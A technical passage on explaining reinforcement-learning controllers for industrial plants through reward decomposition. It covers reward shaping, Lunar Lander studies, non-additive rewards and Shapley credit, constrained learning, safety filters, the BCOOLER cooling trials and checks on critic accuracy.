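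Wiewiora (2011) proved that a table-based learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values start at the potential. The shaping therefore gives the learner a head start, and an operator loses nothing if the display leaves it out. A trained neural network won't reproduce −Φ(*s*) perfectly, so its shaping bar may be slightly above or below zero. The bar's correct value is zero, so the engineer can use that instead of the network's estimate.

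When the potential depends on the move as well as the state, the shaping component does differ between moves. According to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the training program then has to add the potential back to the Q-value when it improves the policy. An explanation needs the same correction, or it will show a difference that the controller never used.

### What happens without the discount factor

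Many programmers write the shaping reward as Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), leaving out the discount factor γ. This makes the shaping component's value depend on the action again, even when γ is 0.99.

Suppose the column's potential is −20 because purity is off target. Move A restores purity at the next step, while after move B purity stays unchanged for ten steps and then recovers. With potential-based shaping, A earns 0 + 20 = 20 points at once. B earns 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2 points in each of the ten steps, or 1.9 in total after discounting, and then 20 points for the recovery, which discounting reduces to 18.1. Without γ in the shaping reward, B would earn nothing during those ten steps.

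| Shaping component | With γ | Without γ |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 20 | 20 |
| Move B | 1.9 + 18.1 = 20 | 0 + 18.1 = 18.1 |
| A minus B | 0 | 1.9 |

The 0.2 points per step exactly offset the delay. Without them, the shaping component favours A by 1.9 points. That is nearly as large as A's 2-point lead over move C in the earlier example, so an error of this size could decide a close choice.

In general, for a run without end, the component Q-value of the plain difference is

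$$Q_{\text{plain}}^{\pi}(s,a)=-\Phi(s)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\Phi(s_{k+1})\right]$$

The extra term is 1 − γ times the discounted sum of all later potentials, which depend on the move. Equivalently, the plain difference equals correct shaping plus an ordinary reward of (1 − γ)Φ(*s′*) at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the controller receives 1 percent of the potential at each step for as long as it runs, so the engineers unintentionally added a small new objective along with the learning aid.

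How much this matters depends on the other reward terms. The progress term in *HOFLON* is a plain difference whose potential is minus the squared error, *e*. Using a plain difference adds −(1 − γ)*e* at each step to a reward that already contains −α*e*. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight on the squared error rises from α to α + 0.01. Unless α is tiny, that changes little, and it pushes the controller to reduce the error, which is already a goal.

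*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) relies more heavily on rewarding progress. Its main reward, also for a polymerisation reactor, is the fall in the concentration and temperature errors from one step to the next. The stated purpose is to encourage steady improvement rather than accuracy at any single step, but the formula does nearly the opposite. Rewarding improvement would not change the best policy if the formula included the discount factor, whereas the plain difference used here adds a small reward for accuracy at every later step. The controller also receives a bonus near the setpoint, so its reward favours accuracy in two ways.

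*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful robot controllers have used simpler shaping terms that lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Engineers who want to explain a plant controller should therefore check the code before they assume that the shaping cancels.

### The evidence from Lunar Lander

The best evidence on shaped rewards comes from a simulated moon landing used in several studies of reward decomposition. The controller gains 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. It also loses 0.3 points for each frame it runs the main engine at full power and 0.03 for each frame it fires a side engine. Shaping rewards encourage the lander to approach the pad slowly and stay upright.

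Juozapaitis and colleagues divided the shaping into tilt, leg contact with the ground, distance to the pad, and speed. The explanations showed that shaping governed almost every decision of the controllers that had learned to land, which surprised the researchers. In a typical case, the lander was close to the pad and the choice was between firing the main engine and doing nothing. Speed and distance to the pad dominated the MSX, and the rewards for the outcome had hardly any effect, although the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most.

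MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different learning method and measure. They tracked each component's share of influence during training and averaged it over ten runs. Distance, tilt and speed kept a large share throughout. The crash penalty's influence was high at first and then declined, which suggests that the controller learned early on to avoid crashes. The landing reward contributed little at the start of training, and several other components never had much influence. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected a "possible overreliance on shaping rewards".

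If the shaping had been potential-based, accurate component values could not have produced either result. Each shaping term would have its own potential, and each would cancel separately. The environment's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, shows why they do not. It computes the potential

$$\Phi=-100\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-100\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}-100\,|\theta|+10\,l_1+10\,l_2$$

from the position (*x*, *y*), the velocity, the tilt θ, and two indicators *l* that are 1 when a leg touches the ground. The shaping reward is the new potential minus the old one, without a discount factor. Both teams trained with a discount factor of 0.99. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe the speed term as a penalty for high velocity, which sounds like a charge for every frame at high speed, but the code rewards and penalizes changes in speed.

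The missing discount factor does create a penalty on every frame. At a speed of 0.5 on the simulator's scale, the speed part of the potential is −50, so the penalty is 0.5 points per frame. Firing the main engine for one frame subtracts only 0.3 points, so it is unsurprising that speed outweighs fuel in the explanations.

The end of the run adds another side effect, because in the last frame the code discards the shaping reward and sets the whole reward to −100 or +100. The potential from the previous frame is therefore never subtracted. If the lander hits the ground at a speed of 0.5, about −50 points remain in the speed component, before discounting, on top of the −100 for the crash. After a gentle landing, almost nothing remains. A speed bar close to the ground therefore includes part of the total penalty for crashing. This applies to the results of MacGlashan and colleagues, who left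 the total reward unchanged, and probably to those of Juozapaitis and colleagues, who changed the simulator only slightly to separate the components.

The crash bar may also be small simply because the compared moves are so short. The simulator runs at 50 frames per second, and the RDX compares two moves that last one frame each. A good controller can make up for one missed frame of thrust, so the chance of a crash is almost the same after both moves, and the crash component hardly differs. This would be true even of a controller whose only objective was to avoid crashing. The same difficulty arises with holding the column for a single five-minute step.

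The landing reward also has less influence because it comes late. According to comments in the code of plangym, a software package that includes a copy of the simulator, shaping adds up to about 100 to 140 points over a flight from the top of the screen to rest on the pad, which is about the size of the landing reward. But shaping arrives in every frame, while a landing reward 200 frames (four seconds) away is discounted to only 13 points.

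The Lunar Lander results therefore show that these controllers chose their moves largely by shaping values. They don't show that shaping has this effect in general, because the simulator's version breaks the rule that would have prevented it. A direct test would add the discount factor to the shaping, set the final potential to zero and retrain the controllers. The true shaping bars would then be zero, and any change in how the lander flies would show how far the original shaping had changed the training objective.

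### Accurate bars for the wrong quantity

The shaping bars for the moon landing may have been accurate, since drQ learned almost exact component values in the grid test described earlier. But a bar can match the controller's true component Q-value and still contain no information about profit or quality, because the controller optimizes whatever the reward measures.

On the column, for example, the purity analyser may be slow, so the engineers might base the quality component on a temperature inside the column. The 12-point advantage of raising the steam would then reflect temperature rather than purity. If the composition of the feed changes, the same temperature corresponds to a different purity. The critic's estimate of the temperature-based component would still be correct, and the display would still show +12 for quality, while the product drifted off specification.

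Zaregarizi and Yavari, for example, calculated their comfort term from the outdoor temperature because their simulator does not output the indoor air temperature, which they list as a limitation. They also assumed fixed values for air speed and physical activity, and set clothing by season. The controller can hardly change any of these inputs, so its comfort component must be nearly the same for every move, and an RDX would show a comfort bar close to zero in every comparison. Such a bar is harmless for potential-based shaping, but here it would mean that the controller is not managing comfort at all.

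The bar would also have helped to interpret their results. Electricity demand in the five houses rose and fell less abruptly under their reward than under one with energy alone. The fluctuations were 1.78 times those under a rule-based controller with their reward, and 2.36 times with the energy-only reward. Zaregarizi and Yavari credit the physics in the comfort term, but the grid term is a more likely cause. It had a weight of 0.2 in their reward and was absent from the energy-only one. The moves barely affect the comfort score, so that score can't have had much influence on which moves were chosen.

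An explanation made of shaping bars fails the operator. The bars may accurately describe the controller, but the operator needs to know about the plant, and "Progress +8, proximity +4" gives no reason to accept or refuse more steam. Renaming the bars "quality" would be worse, because the operator would take them as a forecast of the laboratory results.

The same bars can help an engineer who wrote a reward with energy, quality and a few shaping terms to aid learning see whether the shaping terms now determine the controller's decisions. Neither the total score nor good test performance shows this. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that practitioners need to know when shaping dominates, since they ultimately want to optimize the real reward. They go too far in saying that, to their knowledge, their method is the only way to find out, because an engineer could also remove a shaping term, train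 again and compare the two controllers, though that takes much longer.

The engineer cannot tell from the warning whether relying on shaping has done any harm. The landers whose decisions depended on shaping still landed safely, because low speed near the ground is a good predictor of a safe landing. The danger comes when the shaped quantity stops predicting the goal, as temperature stops predicting purity when the feed changes. To check for harm, the engineer has to run the controller under such conditions and measure the real objectives, such as purity.

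An engineer who finds a shaping term too strong can replace it with a potential-based one. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* also mentions gradually reducing the original term's weight to zero during training. Once the weight reaches zero, the controller learns from the real reward alone, and the shaping bar disappears.

The plant can also show operators the quantities they care about without changing the controller. The critic can have an extra output for a quantity such as measured purity or the actual steam bill, with a weight of zero in the total reward. The controller then ignores that quantity, but the critic still learns to predict it under the existing policy. The display should label it as an expected consequence, because it had no part in the decision. If "quality" is 12 points better for move A while predicted purity is the same for A and B, the operator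 and the engineer can see that the 12 points don't reflect higher predicted purity.

### Merging and splitting the bars

A plant reward with a dozen terms needs fewer than a dozen bars. The engineer can merge components that add up in the reward without error, because their Q-values add up too. For example, the reactor's squared error and proximity bonus could become one bar for setpoint tracking. The engineer can merge them after training by adding the critic's outputs, and can undo the merge at any time.

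Researchers have grouped the reward components of the simulated moon landing in several ways. MacGlashan and colleagues used nine components, five of them for shaping. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version for multi-objective research, has four: the landing outcome, all shaping together, main-engine fuel, and side-engine fuel. The controller's total values could be identical in both, but its explanations would look quite different.

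Splitting an objective into components can make it look small. Suppose a move in the landing task raises the chance of a safe landing by 5 percentage points and lowers the chance of a crash by the same amount. Ignoring the discount, the move gains 5 points on the landing reward and 5 on the crash penalty. If these are shown as separate components, each has a bar of 5, and a shaping bar of 8 would be the longest on the screen. Merging them gives the outcome a single bar of 10, which is longer than the shaping bar. Juozapaitis and colleagues and MacGlashan and colleagues both kept landing and crash separate, which made it somewhat easier for shaping to dominate.

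Grouping also changes the MSX. Compared with move B, the column's move A is 12 points better on quality and its disadvantages total 9 points, so quality alone is sufficient. If the engineers had split quality into three terms worth 5, 4 and 3 points, the MSX would need all three, because the two largest total only 9 and don't outweigh the disadvantages.

| Quality component | Advantages in the MSX | Sum against losses of 9 |
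|---|---|---|
| One term of 12 | Quality | 12 |
| Terms of 5, 4 and 3 | All three | 5 + 4 = 9 is not enough, 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 is |

Splitting the quality term into three leaves the move, the total values and the real advantage in quality unchanged, but the explanation now gives three reasons instead of one. The list of disadvantages also changes. With one quality term, the MSX lists energy as the only critical loss. With three, the losses would have to exceed 5 + 4 = 9 to make the third reason necessary, but they total exactly 9, so strictly no set of disadvantages meets the definition. A program that accepts a tie would list both energy and the smaller margin to flooding. How an engineer divides the quality term therefore determines whether an operator reads about the flooding margin.

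Merging terms can also hide a loss, because gains and losses inside a group cancel. Suppose a column makes one product at the top and another at the bottom. If a move improves the top product by 10 points and worsens the bottom one by 8, a single quality bar shows +2, and an operator whose customer is waiting for the bottom product can't see that it got worse. Cancelling is fine for the reactor's tracking error and proximity bonus, which measure the same thing. A sensible rule is to merge two terms only if the operator would never want to trade one against the other.

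Influence shares ignore signs, so when the program merges components, it must add their gradients before calculating the shares. In the earlier steam flow example, quality had a gradient of +4 and a share of 44 percent, and the flooding constraint had a gradient of −1.5 and a share of 17 percent. Adding the shares gives 61 percent, but the merged component has a gradient of +2.5 and a share of 2.5 out of 6, or 42 percent.

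Since merging is exact and reversible, it makes sense to train the critic with one output for each additive term and group the terms separately for each audience. Operators could see energy, quality, throughput and limits, with each shaping term added to the objective it serves. Engineers should keep the full list, because merging a strong shaping term into "quality" hides the imbalance they need to find. If a shaping term often determines which move is chosen, the engineers should correct the reward before operators use the merged display.

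## What happens when objectives are multiplied, clipped or enforced as limits?

An engineer can merge and split the critic's outputs without error only because the reward is a sum of terms. But some plant rewards multiply two objectives, cap the total, or count only the worst of several measurements. Many plants also leave important limits out of the reward, so no reward component represents them.

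### Where the sum breaks

Suppose a column's reward at each step is its throughput times the fraction of product that meets the specification. In one step it makes 100 tonnes, 60 percent of it on specification, and in the next it makes 80 tonnes, all on specification. Ignoring the discount, the total reward is 60 + 80 = 140. If all of the 100 tonnes and 60 percent of the 80 had met the specification, the total would have been 100 + 48 = 148. In both cases, throughput adds up to 180 tonnes and the fractions add up to 1.6. Separate critics for throughput and the fraction would make the same predictions in both cases, so the total reward can't be calculated from their predictions.

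The product as a whole is still a valid component, and only a split inside it fails. Other operations cause the same difficulty.

| Operation | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the total | Energy −8 and quality −7, with the total cut off at −10 | The terms add up to −15, and the 5 missing points belong to neither |
| Minimum | The lower of two purity scores, 0.7 and 0.9 | The 0.9 has no effect until it falls below 0.7 |
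| Logarithm of a sum | ln(energy cost + maintenance cost) | An extra euro of energy counts for less when maintenance is expensive |
| Square of a sum | (violation 1 + violation 2)² | Each violation makes the other more costly |

Whether a reward splits exactly into its terms often depends on the order of operations in the code. If the engineer caps each term before adding, the capped terms still sum exactly to the reward. The logarithm of a product also splits exactly, since ln(throughput × fraction) equals ln(throughput) + ln(fraction). But an engineer can't take the logarithm of an existing reward just to make it easier to explain, because a controller that maximizes the sum of logarithms avoids low output more strongly than one that maximizes total output and may choose different moves.

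In *Real-time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a Shell study of a simulated reactor system, Singh, Stolte and colleagues trained controllers to choose 52 settings while keeping 228 output variables within bounds. The first controller's penalty was the sum of each violation times a constant, so it can be split by limit. A later controller's penalty was the square of the summed violations, which can't be split this way. If the plant exceeds one limit by 1 unit and another by 2, that penalty is 9. Separately, the violations would give penalties of 1 and 4, so the other 4 points arise only because both limits are broken at once. Squaring each violation before adding would have kept the penalties separate, but the total in this example would have been 5 instead of 9.

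### Dividing a product between its factors

An operator may still want to know how much of a change in the reward comes from throughput and how much from quality. Suppose the plant goes from 80 tonnes, all on specification, to 100 tonnes with 60 percent on specification, so the reward falls from 80 to 60. One way to divide the loss of 20 between the two factors is to change them one at a time, but the split depends on which changes first.

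| Order | Credit to throughput | Credit to quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput first: 80 → 100 → 60 | +20 | −40 | −20 |
| Quality first: 80 → 48 → 60 | +12 | −32 | −20 |
| Average of the two | +16 | −36 | −20 |

The average in the last row is the *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) defines it as a member's expected contribution over all possible orders of joining. For a reward with *n* factors, the credit to factor *i* is

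$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o}\left[v(P_i^{o}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{o})\right]$$

The sum runs over all *n*! orders *o*, and $P_i^{o}$ is the set of factors that change before *i* in that order. The function *v* gives the reward when the factors in a given set have their new values and the rest keep their old ones.

The two orders give different attributions because 8 points of the loss arise only when both factors change. Raising throughput alone would gain 20 points and the drop in quality alone would lose 32, for a total of −12. The remaining −8 comes from the 20 extra tonnes, of which 40 percent are off specification. Changing throughput first assigns this 8-point loss to quality, changing quality first assigns it to throughput, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

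*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) tests for such interactions by arranging the rewards for the four combinations of old and new values in a square and adding up the opposite corners. If the reward were additive, the two sums would be equal. Here they are 80 + 60 = 140 and 100 + 48 = 148, which differ by the same 8 points.

Assigning half to each factor has a good justification. The Shapley value is the only rule that always distributes the whole amount, treats interchangeable factors alike, gives nothing to a factor that never changes the result, and adds up each factor's shares when games are added together. But these are conditions for a fair division, and no measurement on the plant could show that throughput "really" contributed 16 and not 12 or 20. The calculation also relies on combinations that may be physically impossible. If the column went off specification because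 the operator pushed more feed through it, then 100 tonnes at full quality was never achievable.

To use the Shapley value in a component critic, the engineer has to apply it to the reward at every step, compared with a fixed reference point. For throughput *x*, on-specification fraction *y* and reference values $x_0$ and $y_0$, the credits are

$$\phi_x=\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)(y+y_0),\qquad \phi_y=\tfrac{1}{2}(y-y_0)(x+x_0)$$

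They add up to $xy-x_0y_0$, so critics can learn them like any other components. But they depend heavily on the reference point. With 80 tonnes and full quality as the reference, the change again gives +16 and −36. With zero for both, each factor always receives half of the product, so the change gives −10 and −10, and throughput appears to have got worse although it rose by 20 tonnes.

It is usually better to keep the product as one component, called "on-specification output". An operator can immediately understand that it fell by 20 tonnes, and nobody has to choose an order or a reference. If the operator needs more detail, the engineer can rewrite the product as total output minus off-specification output. The plant went from 80 − 0 to 100 − 40, so the two bars are +20 and −40. Changing throughput first gives the same credits, but here they are tonnes that the plant can weigh. Because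 the two terms are added in the reward, critics can learn them exactly.

### A small certain loss or a rare large one

Most limits enter a reward as penalties. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) describes this as the usual practice in process control, even for limits that the plant must never break. The penalty is one more term in the reward sum, so a critic can learn its component Q-value. But a Q-value is an average over possible futures, so it doesn't show how likely the plant is to break the limit, which is what an operator most wants to know.

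When move A (raising the steam) was compared with move B (holding), the constraint component was −3. This could mean that A is certain to lose 3 points, perhaps because the column will run slightly above its preferred pressure, or that A adds a 0.3 percent chance of a flood with a 1,000-point penalty. An operator would probably accept the certain loss without much thought, but might refuse to risk the flood, or accept the risk only after checking that the feed is steady and somebody is available to respond.

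The controller treats the two cases as equal. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that a program maximizing expected return is indifferent between a certain payoff of 100 and a coin flip for 0 or 200. The difference between a sure loss and a rare disaster therefore did not affect the choice of A, but it may be a good reason for the operator to overrule that choice.

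A useful display would show at least the probability of the event, the period that probability covers, and the severity if the event happens. To get the probability, an engineer can train an extra critic, without discounting, on a signal that is 1 at the first flood in the next eight hours and 0 at every other step. If the signal counted every flood, a run with three floods would count as three runs with a flood. If the penalty critic covers the same first event and the same period, dividing its value by the probability gives the average severity, which here is 3 / 0.003 = 1,000 points. Hours of lost production would be more useful to the operator than points.

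These numbers are hard to estimate when events are rare. At a probability of 0.3 percent, an engineer needs about 8,300 simulated runs to see 25 floods, and the estimate would still have a standard error of about 20 percent. The display should show a range or a rough category, because "0.31 percent" would imply more precision than the estimate has.

Some critics learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of its average. A program can use that distribution to calculate the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average result across a chosen fraction of futures, such as the worst 1 percent. In that worst 1 percent, the certain loss is still 3 points, while the average loss from the flood is 300. Unlike component Q-values, these figures don't add up across components. The worst futures for energy may be cold days and the worst for flooding may be days with unsteady feed, so the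 sum may combine losses that never happen together. An RDX should therefore show these figures separately, beside its bars.

Units can be ambiguous in the same way. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) measures discomfort in a simulated house in kelvin-hours outside the permitted temperature range. Ten kelvin-hours could mean that the house was 1 degree too cold for ten hours or 10 degrees too cold for one. The paper also combines too cold and too hot into one cost. A house can't be both at once, so an engineer could easily give each its own output.

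### A critic for cost and a price for the limit

Bloor and colleagues note that suitable penalty coefficients can be hard to find and that penalties don't guarantee strict compliance with a limit. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the engineer specifies the limit instead of the coefficient, which the algorithm works out during training.

The controller has one critic for the reward and another for the *cost*, which measures violations or the use of something scarce. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a budget *d*. A common method combines the two in one expression:

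$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\left[J_c(\pi)-d\right]$$

$J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost. The *multiplier* λ is never negative. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it if the cost is above the budget and lowering it if the cost is below.

This method splits the explanation into two parts without extra work. For moves *a* and *b*, the difference in value is

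$$\Delta Q=\Delta Q_r-\lambda\,\Delta Q_c$$

The budget term λ*d* is the same for every move, so it cancels when two moves are compared. Suppose the constraint limits the minutes the column spends above a flooding threshold, and move A adds half a minute compared with move B. At a multiplier of 6 points per minute, the constraint bar is −3. If retraining raised the multiplier to 12 and the predictions stayed the same, the bar would be −6 and A's lead over B would shrink from 5 points to 2, although A would still add only half a minute. The display should therefore show the minutes and the multiplier separately.

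The reward critic can be split further into energy, quality and throughput. The additivity proof assumes that all components share a discount factor, but the constrained formulation allows the cost to have its own. If the cost and reward discount factors differ, the constraint bar reflects a longer or shorter time horizon than the other bars. The policy may still maximize the weighted sum, but the bars no longer add up to the Q-value of any single reward.

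At the best solution, the multiplier is a *shadow price*, the amount of reward the plant would gain if the budget rose by one unit. Rawat demonstrates this with a simulated factory that can use cheap, dirty energy or expensive, clean energy. Without a limit, a learned controller emitted about 99 tons of carbon dioxide (discounted), compared with a budget of 31.35 tons. The exact shadow price was 1.20, so one more ton in the budget would have raised profit by about 1.20. The constrained learner learned a multiplier of 1.40, kept emissions at 28.4 tons, and earned 178.4, compared with the best possible 186.4.

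An explanation of the learned controller should use the learned multiplier, 1.40, because that is the weight the controller applied. A manager deciding whether to buy a larger carbon allowance should use the exact price, 1.20, because the learned multiplier overstates the value of another ton by a sixth. On a real plant nobody knows the exact price, so the manager would have to retrain the controller with a slightly larger budget and measure the gain.

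A multiplier does not always measure the trade-off between a limit and the plant's other objectives. If it is zero, the limit does not restrict the plant on average. If it stays at the highest value the engineers allow, the limit is probably impossible to meet. Liebeskind and colleagues set the discomfort budget at zero, although the house can start a run outside its temperature range and has no cooling. The multiplier could then only rise, and it reached its maximum of 100. A constraint bar based on this figure would reflect the cap in the training program, not the value of comfort.

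Their results also show that the weight on a limit strongly affects how a controller behaves. Treating comfort as a hard limit changed energy use by 7 to 33 percent compared with the highest ordinary penalty weight they tested, while the choice of algorithm at that weight changed it by at most 2 percent. As the weight rose, the energy needed to avoid one kelvin-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold. An operator who sees only a long comfort bar can't tell whether the house is about to get cold or the controller puts a very high weight on a tenth of a degree.

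A multiplier controls the expected total of the constrained quantity, so many good runs can offset a few bad ones. A limit that the plant must respect at every moment usually needs a safeguard outside the reward.

### When the limit never enters the reward

A *safety filter* checks each move before the plant carries it out. It replaces an unsafe move with a safe default or the closest safe move, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). Another approach removes unsafe moves before the controller chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a program that calculates the risk of every move in every state and blocks any move whose risk exceeds a threshold.

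Suppose the column's engineers replace the flooding penalty with such a filter and, for simplicity, the other component values stay the same. Move D would raise the steam further than move A.

| Move | Energy | Quality | Throughput | Constraint | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: raise the steam | −42 | −8 | +95 | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| B: hold | −36 | −20 | +93 | 0 | 37 | Yes |
| D: raise the steam further | −47 | −4 | +99 | 0 | 48 | No |

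The controller chooses A only because the filter forbids D, but the constraint bar is zero for every move, and the RDX for A against B lists quality, throughput and energy. In the comparison with D, A scores 3 points worse. A negative sum normally means that the policy's choice conflicts with the critic's scores, but here both may be working properly, so the display has to show that D was not available.

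The limit can still affect the other bars. If the critic learned with the filter in place, its predictions include the effects of blocked moves. For example, a move that takes the column close to flooding may force the controller to cut the feed an hour later, so the critic predicts lower throughput. The operator would see the loss of throughput but not that the flooding limit caused it. If the critic learned without the filter, its values describe a plant that can make moves the filter would block.

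Bounds on a valve or motor cause a similar problem for influence, which measures how quickly each component's value changes with the move. In the heat-pump controllers of Liebeskind and colleagues, the policy network can output a setting outside the permitted range, which the program clips to the nearest bound. A small change in the output then doesn't affect the heat pump, so every component's gradient with respect to that output is zero. The measure would show no influence from energy or comfort, although the bound determines the setting. An engineer should calculate the gradients at the setting the equipment receives and mark that setting as at its bound.

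### An energy reward and 83 limits

The best real example is a cooling controller called BCOOLER. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials of it that Google and DeepMind ran at two sites with the building-systems company Trane. One site was a university cooling plant that served several buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

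Luo and colleagues defined the reward solely as the negative of the energy the cooling plant used in each five-minute step. They handled comfort and equipment safety through 59 limits on the controller's own settings and 24 limits on later measurements. One of the 24 capped the temperature of the chilled water leaving the plant at 45 °F (about 7 °C). They considered penalties but found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" for these limits.

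BCOOLER therefore had a network with 25 outputs, one for energy and one for each of the 24 measurements. From records of real operation, each measurement output learned to predict the highest or lowest value over the next 15 minutes, depending on whether the limit was a ceiling or a floor. Ten such networks, with different random starting points, made every prediction. At each step the controller then did the following:

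1. It generated up to 100,000 candidate moves that satisfied the 59 limits on settings.
2. It predicted energy use and the 24 measurements for each candidate.
3. It discarded a candidate if any predicted measurement came too close to its limit. The margin was one standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions, so greater disagreement required a larger margin.
4. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy, after adding a similar margin for disagreement. In 5 percent of steps it tried another promising candidate in order to learn.

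If no candidate was left, the system went back to the old rules. It also used rules to set how many chillers to run, because that choice has effects well beyond 15 minutes.

The trials lasted three months at each site, with BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller running on alternate days. After adjustment for weather and cooling demand, BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Luo and colleagues show the results by limit for one trial, in which BCOOLER respected the measurement limits about as often as Trane's controller.

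Reward decomposition could explain very little about these decisions, because with one reward component the RDX is a single energy bar. Suppose a warmer water setpoint would save 10 kilowatts, and the networks predict a peak water temperature of 44.7 °F with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F. The sum, 45.2 °F, is above the ceiling, so the controller discards that setpoint and picks one that uses more power. The energy bar would show that the chosen setpoint is worse than the discarded one, but the reason for the choice is in the networks' output for water temperature.

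When Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER's moves with those of the old controller, they several times found that the old controller had made a move that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. They then worked with Trane to relax the limits. An engineer who saw only the energy bar in a reward decomposition could not have found these cases.

A display for such a controller could use the predictions the controller already makes. For each blocked alternative, it could show the limit, the predicted value and the margin. It could also find the lowest-energy candidate that only one limit had blocked and show how much energy that candidate would have saved. This saving indicates how much extra energy the limit required at that moment, somewhat like a Lagrange multiplier. If a filter changes moves after the controller has chosen them, the plant would have to log both the requested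 and the executed move.

### Predicting outcomes, rewarded or not

As BCOOLER's measurement outputs suggest, the zero-weight output proposed earlier for measured purity works for any quantity the plant records. Extra critics could predict kilowatt-hours, tonnes of product, hours off specification or the chance of a flood under the policy the plant runs, with its filters in place.

Such predictions are called *general value functions*. In *GVFs in the Real World*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained them on data from a Canadian drinking-water plant, without a reward. A network learned to predict discounted sums of future sensor readings, such as the pressure on a filter membrane. Its predictions had a lower normalized error than forecasts of a single reading a fixed number of steps ahead. They were also better when the network kept learning during the test period, because river water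 changes with the seasons and sensors drift and get cleaned. These predictions assumed the plant would keep running as usual, but comparing moves requires critics that take the move as an input.

For the column, the display might look like this, with the penalty for flooding back in the reward:

| Expected over the next eight hours | A: raise the steam | B: hold | C: cut the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
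| Steam energy, kWh | 8,400 | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Product, tonnes | 95 | 93 | 81 |
| Time off specification, hours | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a flood | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Cooling water, m³ (not in the reward) | 410 | 350 | 320 |

A fixed period makes these figures easier to compare with meter readings. Luo and colleagues chose one for BCOOLER partly because building managers understand it more easily than discounting. The table also lists tonnes and hours off specification in separate rows, so nobody needs to divide a shared loss between them, as they would after multiplying the objectives.

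The table can't show why the controller chose A. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) object in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* that a controller may not use extra predictions of any kind when it chooses, so differences between them need not explain its preference. They therefore build the controller from two networks. One predicts a chosen set of outcomes, and the other calculates the Q-value from those predictions alone.

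The second network can combine the outcomes non-linearly, so Lin and colleagues need a rule for dividing the result among them. Their rule follows a straight line from the predictions for the rejected move to those for the chosen move, adding up each outcome's effect along the way. The resulting credits always sum to the difference between the two Q-values. If the network had learned to multiply throughput by the on-specification fraction, the earlier example would again give +16 and −36. When the outcomes are combined by taking a minimum, this rule and the Shapley value can give different credits. The method also requires training a new controller, so it doesn't help operators who want to keep their existing one.

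For an existing controller, the extra predictions show the effects of each move but don't explain why the controller chose it. Move A uses 60 cubic metres more cooling water than B, and an operator may refuse it for that reason during a drought. But if the controller chooses C on another day and C uses less water, the saving is incidental, because water use played no part in the choice. The controller will use just as much water when it is scarce as when it is plentiful, unless someone adds water to the reward or sets a limit on it.

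## How can the component values be checked, especially at unfamiliar operating points?

The figures on the column's display are a neural network's estimates, and most of them are never tested. The plant carries out move A but not B or C, so nobody sees what rewards those moves would have produced. The estimates are also least reliable when the optimizer has taken the column into conditions that were rare in training, which is often when an operator wants an explanation.

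### Where the errors come from

Some component values are wrong because they predict returns under a policy other than the one the plant is running. HRA's values have this problem from the start, since each head is trained as if the next action will be the best one for its own reward component. An accurate critic can also become wrong later if engineers retrain the policy, add a safety filter or narrow a valve's range, but the display still uses the old critic.

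Other values belong to the right policy but are inaccurate. The network may lack an input it needs, or the training program may have a fault. Small errors can grow because the critic learns each value partly from its own estimate of the next one. For a fixed policy, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, give 1/(1 − γ) as the largest factor by which an error made at each step can grow. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, targets that are always 0.1 points too high can make a component value 10 points too high.

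The remaining cause is the shortage of data about moves that a finished controller rarely makes, so the value of move C may be a guess based on other states. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) defines this *extrapolation error* as

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{B}}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}_{\mathcal{B}}(s,a)$$

where $Q_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the Q-value in the real plant and $Q_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the Q-value in a plant that behaves exactly as the records suggest. Giving rare records more weight in training doesn't help if the move is missing altogether.

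These errors tend to inflate the value of the move the controller chooses. If three moves are equally good and the critic's errors on them are −3, 0 and +4 points, the controller picks the one with +4. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that when training uses only stored records, the search for the best next move can select one that the records never contained, and later updates carry its inflated value back to earlier states.

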